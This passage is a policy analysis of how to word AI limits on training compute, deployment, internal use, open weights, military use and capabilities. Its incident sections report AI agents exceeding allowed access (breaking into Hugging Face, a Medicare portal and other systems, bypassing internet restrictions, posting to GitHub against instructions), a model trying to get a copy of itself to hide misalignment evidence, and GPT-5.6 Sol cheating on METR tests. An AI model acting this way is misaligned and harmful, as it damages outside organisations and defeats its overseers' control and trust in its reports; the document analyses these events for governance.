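- If the text covers students of large teachers, the model is covered whenever its teacher took more than 10^26.
- New York's original clause would probably have covered it too. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the student's compute would cost about $14 million.

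The model is already above the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the allowance would matter for students trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, is a partial substitute for a distillation clause. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the teacher is ten times the student's size and generates all the student's training text, generating that text takes 20 operations for every six used to train the student. That adds about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP to the student's 2 × 10^25, for a total of 8.7 × 10^25. This is more than four times the original count but still below 10^26, because the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher isn't counted.

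The tenfold figure is only a rough guide. Pistillo and Villalobos base it on a mix of results, some comparing model size and others training compute. Two small language models, DistilBERT and TinyBERT, were respectively 40% and 7.5 times smaller than their teachers. MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher. In one direct comparison of performance at different amounts of compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Other results come from reinforcement-learning agents. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure how much compute distillation saves.

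The clause based on the teacher needs no such estimate, but the regulator must know which teacher the developer used, and the developer may never have released it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large model, keeps it private, and sells only a student below the threshold. Under New York's law, the private teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but the company could deploy the student without the transparency report required for a frontier model.

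Model expansion raises similar problems. A developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training, which takes less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. New York's formula adds later material modifications to the original run, so it should catch an expansion that takes the combined compute above 10^26, but it doesn't adjust for the compute saved. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, so a limit adjusted to match would fall from 10^26 to between 8 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. The studies behind this range mostly used small models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium, and the 76% comes from DeiT-B, an image model. It isn't safe to assume that the same percentages hold for a model thousands of times larger, so a drafter who wants to cover expansion would do better to lower the general limit than to set a special one for expanded models.

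### Inference in place of training

On one mathematics benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts at each problem improved results as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, increasing inference compute a thousandfold had the same effect as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold.

In general, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference saves an estimated 99% or so of training compute, and the gains mostly level off beyond that. The exceptions are mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the usual inference can replace 99.9% to 99.99% of training compute. Checking an answer in these subjects is often easier than finding one, which helps explain why more attempts keep improving results.

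To bring inference into a training limit, Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into the training compute that it replaces. They take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which would normally use about 10^11 FLOP to answer a request. If the developer used a thousand times as much, 10^14, that would be worth a hundredfold increase in training, and the regulator would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP. (Their printed example uses 10^15, which is ten thousand times the usual amount.)

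The conversion would be hard to enforce. The same model may use 10^11 FLOP for one customer's request and 10^14 for another's, and customers can often choose how much to use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The regulator would also lose one of the main advantages of a training limit, which is that developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. The exchange rate also varies by task, so a single rate would overstate what inference adds in some fields and understate it in others.

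More recent evidence is mixed on how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving as inference compute rose 10,000-fold. It also cautions that a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, since getting past each plateau has taken researchers considerable work. Ansari's 2026 paper still uses a hundredfold saving in training compute to illustrate the problem, the same as the older estimate.

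*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests adding a second, lower training threshold. A drafter could attach a condition on use to it, so that the limit covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model above 10^24 FLOP that an operator runs with more than a set amount of compute per task. The condition on use would bind whoever runs the model, since a developer that has published the weights no longer controls how much inference others use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a reason for some optimism. If dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large computing clusters may be able to produce them, and governments that enforce a training limit would already be monitoring those clusters.

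### How fast a fixed limit ages

A limit on training compute ages because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. It will take a tenth of today's compute when r^t = 10, which happens after 1 / log10(r) years.

| Yearly reduction factor, r | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed two years later for an ability that takes 10^26 today |
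|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The lowest and highest rates are the ends of the range that Barnett gives for past progress, drawing on Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). The middle rate is only an illustration. The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, and the difference compounds each year. By the time of a two-year review, a limit would be about nine times too high at the lowest rate and 3,600 times too high at the highest.

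The highest rate is hard to believe over two years. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today using less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Progress that fast may hold for a particular ability or a short period, but a drafter shouldn't assume that it will last or that a rate of 3 is a safe default.

The same formula can help a drafter choose the initial limit. Suppose experts believe that a certain danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the parties will review the limit every two years. To hold until the first review, the limit has to start at 10^27 / r^2, which is 1.1 × 10^26 if r is 3 and 2.8 × 10^25 if r is 6. Heim and Koessler suggest a further margin of about a factor of ten for improvements in post-training, which they say can be equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute. That margin would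 lower the limit to about 10^25 or less, where it would cover many more harmless models.

Cheaper chips add to the problem because more developers can afford a given amount of compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. The compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold each year, so the cost of that ability falls about fourfold a year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million to match two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch many more organisations, including some that were previously too small for regulators to notice.

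A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as it ages. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos had counted about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26 at the end of 2024. A regulator could receive more reports than it can read, while newer models with the same abilities fall below the threshold.

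Drafters have to decide what the limit is for before deciding whether it should rise or fall over time. If the aim is to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability, the limit has to fall. If the aim is to keep a regulator informed about the most advanced models, it should rise with them. The AI Act is closer to the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler infer that its compute threshold should move with the frontier. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the Act sets no formula for doing so.

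An early draft of California's SB 1047 set a limit meant to stay current as training methods improved. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A more efficient training method could take a model below a fixed limit, but would not have taken it out of this draft's scope. However, developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. The final bill went back to a fixed number of operations.

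### Whether compute should be the trigger at all

The researcher Sara Hooker questions the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points to the techniques already described, such as heavier inference, which can make a model much more dangerous without adding to its training total. On this view, a better definition of training compute would not fix the thresholds, because training compute is itself a poor measure of risk.

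Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They want it only as a first filter before capability tests and risk assessments. EU law already has filters like this. For example, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, though user numbers do not measure harm.

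*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports the filter, arguing that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. It adds that a mistaken threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork if developers only have to register their models, but a government that restricts how they deploy those models needs a careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to change the criteria.

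The reply is persuasive about models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, since a later assessment can release them, but less so about dangerous models below the threshold, which are never assessed. Under American state law, the distilled model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is one of these. The California Legislature foresaw this problem in the findings that introduce *California SB 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might require further legislation.

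How much this matters depends on how quickly training compute stops predicting capability. Heim and Koessler expected the link to weaken gradually, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Hooker expected the link to be unstable. OpenAI's success with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, is some evidence for Hooker's view. But it is a single case and both models were very large, so it does not show that a model with a hundredth of the compute can compete at the frontier.

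For laws that require only reports or tests, the best response to Hooker's criticism is a lower first threshold with light duties. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. A regulator could have asked all of them for a short notification and kept the demanding requirements for models that did worrying things in tests. The numbers have grown since, but a short form takes little work even for a few hundred models. A treaty that bans training above a limit has no second stage to correct errors, so Heim and Koessler's reply does not apply to it. Its drafters have to justify the number itself and keep lowering it.

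## Writing a limit on deployment: release, internal use and single uses

An agreement can limit what a developer does with a model instead of how the developer trains it. Most limits of this kind start at public release. In June 2026, for example, the White House ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend use of its advanced Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. According to the German broadcaster DW, the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

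During the same weeks, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release, so a limit on release could not apply to them. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) in those training runs had already found ways onto the internet from environments that OpenAI meant to keep closed.

### Incidents before release in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations'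 systems.

OpenAI has disclosed other cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that went against instructions and posted its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) covers a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on an agent that got around its internet restrictions during training.

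| Incident | Stage of the model's life | Harm to outsiders | Kind of rule that would have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and limited private data | Testing; training for the earlier behaviour |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Testing, in an outside partner's environment | Claude obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of one company's data; its hostile code ran on 15 real systems; it broke into a third organisation's application | Testing |
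| Medicare portal, June | Testing, according to OpenAI | An agent obtained non-public statistics; OpenAI says it accessed no personal health records | Testing |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Training | None reported, though an agent sent unauthorised questions to an outside chatbot | Training |
| Long-horizon model and GitHub, disclosed in July | An internal evaluation, during a period of limited internal use | An unauthorised public post, whose method other people then used | Internal use or testing, depending on the definition |

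A release rule would have covered none of these. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic tests, the developers had left off safeguards they use in public products to measure what the models themselves could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A company can therefore meet every safeguard requirement for a released product while running a less restricted version of the same model in a test.

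A rule on training might have helped in the Hugging Face case, because the behaviour began during training. OpenAI traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Unauthorised communication between agents then increased over a training run that contributed to the model. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A duty to report such behaviour in training could have given those leaders the information before the break-in.

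This account of the training stage is OpenAI's own. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

A testing rule also has to specify whom it binds, because developers do not run every test. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July the UK government's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the institute's tests. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it.

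In a separate test by Irregular, a testing contractor, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's three cases also happened in Irregular's test environment. A rule that covered only developers testing their own models might not bind the institute or the contractor. The drafter should put the duty to contain a test on both the developer and whoever controls the environment.

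The list may exaggerate how much risk arises before release, because the companies found these cases by searching test and training runs, which would not include a customer using a released model to commit fraud. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Conduct that an AI law does not cover may still violate another law. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated such a law. But laws against hacking usually require a person to have intended the access, which would be hard to prove when a company was running a test and its agent went beyond it.

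### Internal deployment in European and Californian law

The AI Act has no separate rule for internal deployment, so lawyers have to work out from its general definitions whether it applies. Pistillo, in work that Ansari cites, argues that it does, with only narrow exceptions. The text gives some support for this, because the Act covers providers who put an AI system "into service" in the EU and defines that phrase to include supplying a system for the provider's own use.

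Other parts of the Act make his position harder to defend. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places the model on the market. Under a recital, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

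Suppose a company in Paris uses an unreleased model to write code for a product it sells. The work is arguably essential to the product, so the company would struggle to rely on the recital. If the company only tests the model's hacking skills, as OpenAI did, the exclusion for testing probably applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant to keep its test environment closed. A company that used the model only in San Francisco could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

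So even if Pistillo is right about internal use, the Act would probably not have covered most of the 2026 incidents. Ansari adds that nobody has properly worked out how the Act's duties would operate when a company runs a model internally.

California's SB 53 is clearer. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. It covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

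These duties concern assessment. The developer has to report an incident only if it is a "critical safety incident", which is narrowly defined. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Under the law, "catastrophic" applies only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

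The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether California's law required a report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably argue either side. The case for reporting the agent in the September training run would be even weaker.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* now calls for broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company had already acknowledged in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

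The best-known case for regulating internal deployment predates these incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that a company could use its models to automate AI research until people lost control of them, and that a small group could use private systems to gain great power before anyone outside noticed. It recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal systems, control who may use those systems and for what, and share some information with governments.

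The 2026 incidents support Apollo's general point that unreleased models can harm outsiders. They also suggest that a rule on staff use would be too narrow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not helping employees with their work, and a policy on which employees could use the model would not have stopped them.

The GitHub case shows how hard it can be to separate testing from use. OpenAI says the model was in limited internal use, but the unauthorised post happened during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark. The model was instructed to send its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access. If a developer's duties covered only use or only evaluation, it could avoid them by classifying the session as the other. Applying the same rule to both would remove that incentive.

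### How labels decide what is covered

A public release can also fall outside a rule if the developer decides what to call it. In 2023 several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to the White House to publish reports on significant new public models. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The public could already use the model, but Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google also said it had tested the model for safety. It published a card about three weeks after the release.

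OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month and said it would not publish a separate safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The company later added that GPT-4.1 gave people no new ways to interact with it and was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3 model.

OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's, because a model that adds little to what is already available probably adds little risk. Calling a model "experimental" doesn't change what the public can do with it. But in both cases the company applied the label itself, and without the missing report, outsiders had less information to judge it by. An agreement should instead refer to facts that others can check, such as whether people outside the company can send the model requests. If it exempts models that are weaker than existing ones, it should require the developer to publish the test results that justify the exemption.

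Limited access also makes it harder to define when deployment starts. In September 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, and reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Under California's definition, deployment starts when the first outside customer gets the model for ordinary use. Under a rule that refers to "general availability", it would start later, and the version with full cyber capabilities, which would concern a government most, might never be covered.

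A single model may also have several versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. If a law requires one safety report per model, the developer could report tests of only the more restricted version. Requiring a report for each set of safeguards would cover both versions, but the developer would have to repeat some tests whenever it adjusted a filter. A reasonable compromise would be to require one report on the underlying model, tested without safeguards, and a short supplement for each version that people can use.

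How a company labels an incident matters too. From 24 May to 22 June 2026, OpenAI's agents edited pages on an outside wiki, and put up backup pages when a moderator started deleting their work. OpenAI did not treat this as a security incident, according to SiliconANGLE. The company said it had historically handled misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions, largely as a research question for publications such as system cards. CTech reports that OpenAI also said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment.

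The Medicare case shows what happens without such a standard. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, and told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts.

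A reporting duty could avoid these arguments if it depended on the effect on outsiders. It might read: "A developer shall notify the owner of any computer system that its model has accessed without permission, at any stage of the model's development or use." This would have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents whether OpenAI filed them under research or security. It would also produce many notices. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, some of which may have been minor. The text could allow a developer to report minor incidents in batches, provided it reports serious ones at once.

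### After a developer publishes the weights

Many duties on deployment depend on somebody controlling the model. A company that offers a model through an app can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, a law may still define everyone who downloads them as a deployer, but a regulator has no list of these people, and the company cannot carry out their duties.

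Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and rated the technology behind 15 of them as in commercial production. But those ratings are for models that large commercial providers run, and Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a limitation. People can also remove safeguards inside a published model by fine-tuning it. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, can still apply to people who keep using that company.

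A rule on open weights is therefore most useful if it applies before publication. It could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them, and to delay publication if the results exceed a stated limit. A delay would hold back outside researchers, who use open models to study how AI systems work without asking a company's permission. Delaying a weak model would add very little safety, so the rule needs a threshold that exempts most models.

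Such a rule would not stop a developer in a country outside the agreement from publishing a similar model. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the capabilities of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. If that happens, requirements for how a few large companies test their models will cover a shrinking share of the risk.

### Agreements on a single military use

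Governments sometimes regulate one use of AI without restricting the models. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of enforcement, but both governments published it.

The statement covers only the final decision. Either country may still use AI to detect an incoming attack, recommend targets, or direct conventional missiles at the other's nuclear forces. Under the statement, a president who has a few minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system still controls the decision. Covering that danger would require the text to address the systems that inform the president, which both militaries would be much more reluctant to discuss.

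Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main source for it is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it to CNBC. Rediff (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. According to VOA, the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

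Rediff reports that China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This version describes a proposal and does not mention military decisions or major actions. Neither government could point to an agreed text if a dispute arose.

Bessent's words allow two readings. If the understanding covers only "major" actions, each side may let AI act alone in smaller ones, such as shooting down a drone or disabling a computer network, and each can decide for itself which actions count as small. If it covers every military decision, the limit is much wider, but "involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of 100 targets without checking any of them.

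On either reading, both sides may use AI to advise commanders. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits establish which decisions must stay with humans. A written limit could list these decisions, such as any attack on another state's territory, and require a named officer to review the evidence for each one. This would slow operations, a serious objection for militaries that want AI for its speed.

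An earlier agreement between the United States and China is also vague about what would trigger it. In September 2026 the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government website during a test, as OpenAI's did in Australia, the agreement as announced would not settle whether the United States had to notify China.

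Since 2014, states at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They have argued largely about how to define these weapons. The US Defense Department's policy defines them broadly, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 working paper. To count, a weapon would have to meet all of these conditions:

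- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It can learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

A drone that searches an area after launch and attacks the military vehicles it picks out, but that its operator can still call back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not one under China's, because the operator can stop it. A ban using China's definition would allow almost every autonomous weapon that an army is likely to want, since commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop. In 2022 China suggested banning "unacceptable" systems with the features in its definition while allowing others that remain under human control.

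A ban that used the broad definition would instead cover too much, including defensive guns on warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which a human operator may be too slow to do. Many states therefore favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Under that approach, an agreement would ban weapons that meet a narrower definition and regulate all others that meet the broad one.

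The expert group that negotiates under the convention works by consensus, so any member can insist on a narrow text. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks.

### Alternative wordings for "deploy"

A drafter who wants to regulate model deployment in general can define "deployment" in several ways. The table applies four of these definitions to the five rows of 2026 incidents.

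| "Deploy" means to ... | 2026 incidents covered | What it leaves free | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a model available to the public | None | Limited access, internal use, testing and training | Few reports, but developers may postpone "public" release |
| make a model available to anyone outside the developer | Possibly Anthropic's, if the testing partner had access to the model | Internal use, in-house testing and training | Outside testers may have to wait for paperwork |
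| do so, or use the model internally for anything except developing or testing it | The same, and possibly the GitHub post | In-house testing and training | Developers must track staff use and fix a starting date |
| run a model for any purpose, including training and testing, with tools that can execute code or send data | All five | Use without such tools | Continuous monitoring, and a burden on small research groups without a further trigger |

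The third wording is the obvious way to cover internal deployment, and it would help with the dangers that Apollo described. But its exception for development and testing would exclude most of the incidents that actually happened. Without the exception, a researcher who tried 20 versions of a model in a week would need 20 full safety reports if the law required one before each deployment.

The fourth wording is close to a rule OpenAI has adopted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools after finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that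 a serious alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. A company that spends $100 million on such runs would pay an extra $20 million. A university group that spends $50,000 would pay only $10,000 more for computing, but it would also need people ready to answer alerts at any hour, which it probably could not afford. OpenAI's capability trigger avoids this burden for weaker models, and a law could use a similar one. An exemption for "research" would be much less safe, because a large company could describe most of its training and testing as research.

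Monitoring may also save money later. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search through data on potential misalignment incidents, according to Information Age. Monitoring would leave fewer incidents to find this way, but some searches would still be needed because monitors miss things.

The wording should not exempt runs that a developer believes are isolated. In the September case, OpenAI assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, not knowing that this was false. If a law applied only to models "with internet access", both companies could have concluded in good faith that it did not cover their runs.

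It would be better to leave "deploy" with its ordinary meaning and attach separate duties to separate activities. A drafter could combine these clauses:

- **Training, testing and internal use:** "A developer shall contain and monitor every run in which a covered model can execute code or send data, whether or not the developer intends it to reach the internet."
- **Outside access:** "A developer shall assess a covered model before making it available to any third party, except to evaluators under contained conditions."
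- **Publication of weights:** "A developer shall test a covered model with its safeguards removed before publishing its weights."

Under the first clause, the researcher with 20 versions needs a secure environment and a working monitor, but not a new report for each version. The clause does not require public safeguards during tests, so developers could still find out what a model can do without them. Tests would be somewhat less realistic than the UK institute's, which allowed internet access so that its agents could work more like human attackers. A permit for open-internet tests that lists the outside services the model may use would preserve some of that realism but require more preparation.

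## Writing a limit on dangerous capabilities or on named companies

All three clauses apply to a "covered model", which the drafter still has to define. Training compute is the usual test. An agreement can instead cover models with a particular dangerous ability, or cover certain companies whatever models they build.

### Writing a capability threshold

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before a rule applies. The best-known examples are in voluntary company policies. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons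 (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2).

Words such as "many" and "novel" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and according to Reuters it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

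An agreement that borrowed these thresholds should therefore state how much doubt it allows. It could cover only models that have shown the ability in tests, or every model whose developer cannot rule the ability out. The second wording covers a model sooner. It also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because good evidence that a model lacks the ability can exempt it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests setting a threshold by starting from the amount of risk that society will accept. Analysts would then map how a model could cause a given harm and identify the capability that would push the risk past that level.

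Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by at most one percentage point. Analysts estimate that 20 groups will attempt such an attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, for a total of about 2%. The model may raise each group's chance to at most 0.15%, which makes the total about 3%. The threshold is therefore the level of hacking skill at which the model improves an attacker's chances by half.

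If 40 groups tried instead of 20, the same model would add two percentage points, and the threshold would be too high. American aviation regulators can limit the worst equipment failures to one per billion flight-hours because they have long experience with aircraft. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to support a limit of that kind. They would use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability tests.

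### Dangers that capability tests miss

A capability threshold works only for abilities that somebody thought to list. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, "catastrophic risk" covers three kinds of conduct by a model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
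- evading the control of its developer or user

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". If a model carried out 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but its developer could argue that no single incident came near the law's $1 billion minimum.

Abilities that are each below their thresholds can be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks any non-public data on making biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might pass its own test, but together they could pose a serious risk. A drafter can require tests of each model together with the other models and tools that people are likely to connect to it. Testers cannot try every combination, so they would have to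 start with those the developer's staff already use.

A test can also miss an ability that the model has. The model may refuse the task, run out of computing time, or behave differently because it recognises the test. METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and observed the model reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

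METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes testers cannot tell whether a model has done this before deployment without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Capability triggers can also discourage testing because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a developer takes on new duties only if it finds a dangerous ability. An agreement can counter this by requiring tests for every model above a compute threshold, but developers would then not have to test a small dangerous model.

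The Californian law also leaves each large developer to define and publish its own capability thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does the same, and a large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that set a very high threshold could comply fully and rarely have to do anything. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

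### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 24-hour limit

Even an outside test with a numerical result can leave it unclear whether a treaty covers a model. For example, a treaty might cover any model with a "time horizon" above 24 hours. METR estimates this figure, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's result depends on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

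| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The test suite, which METR (2026) enlarged in January, has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

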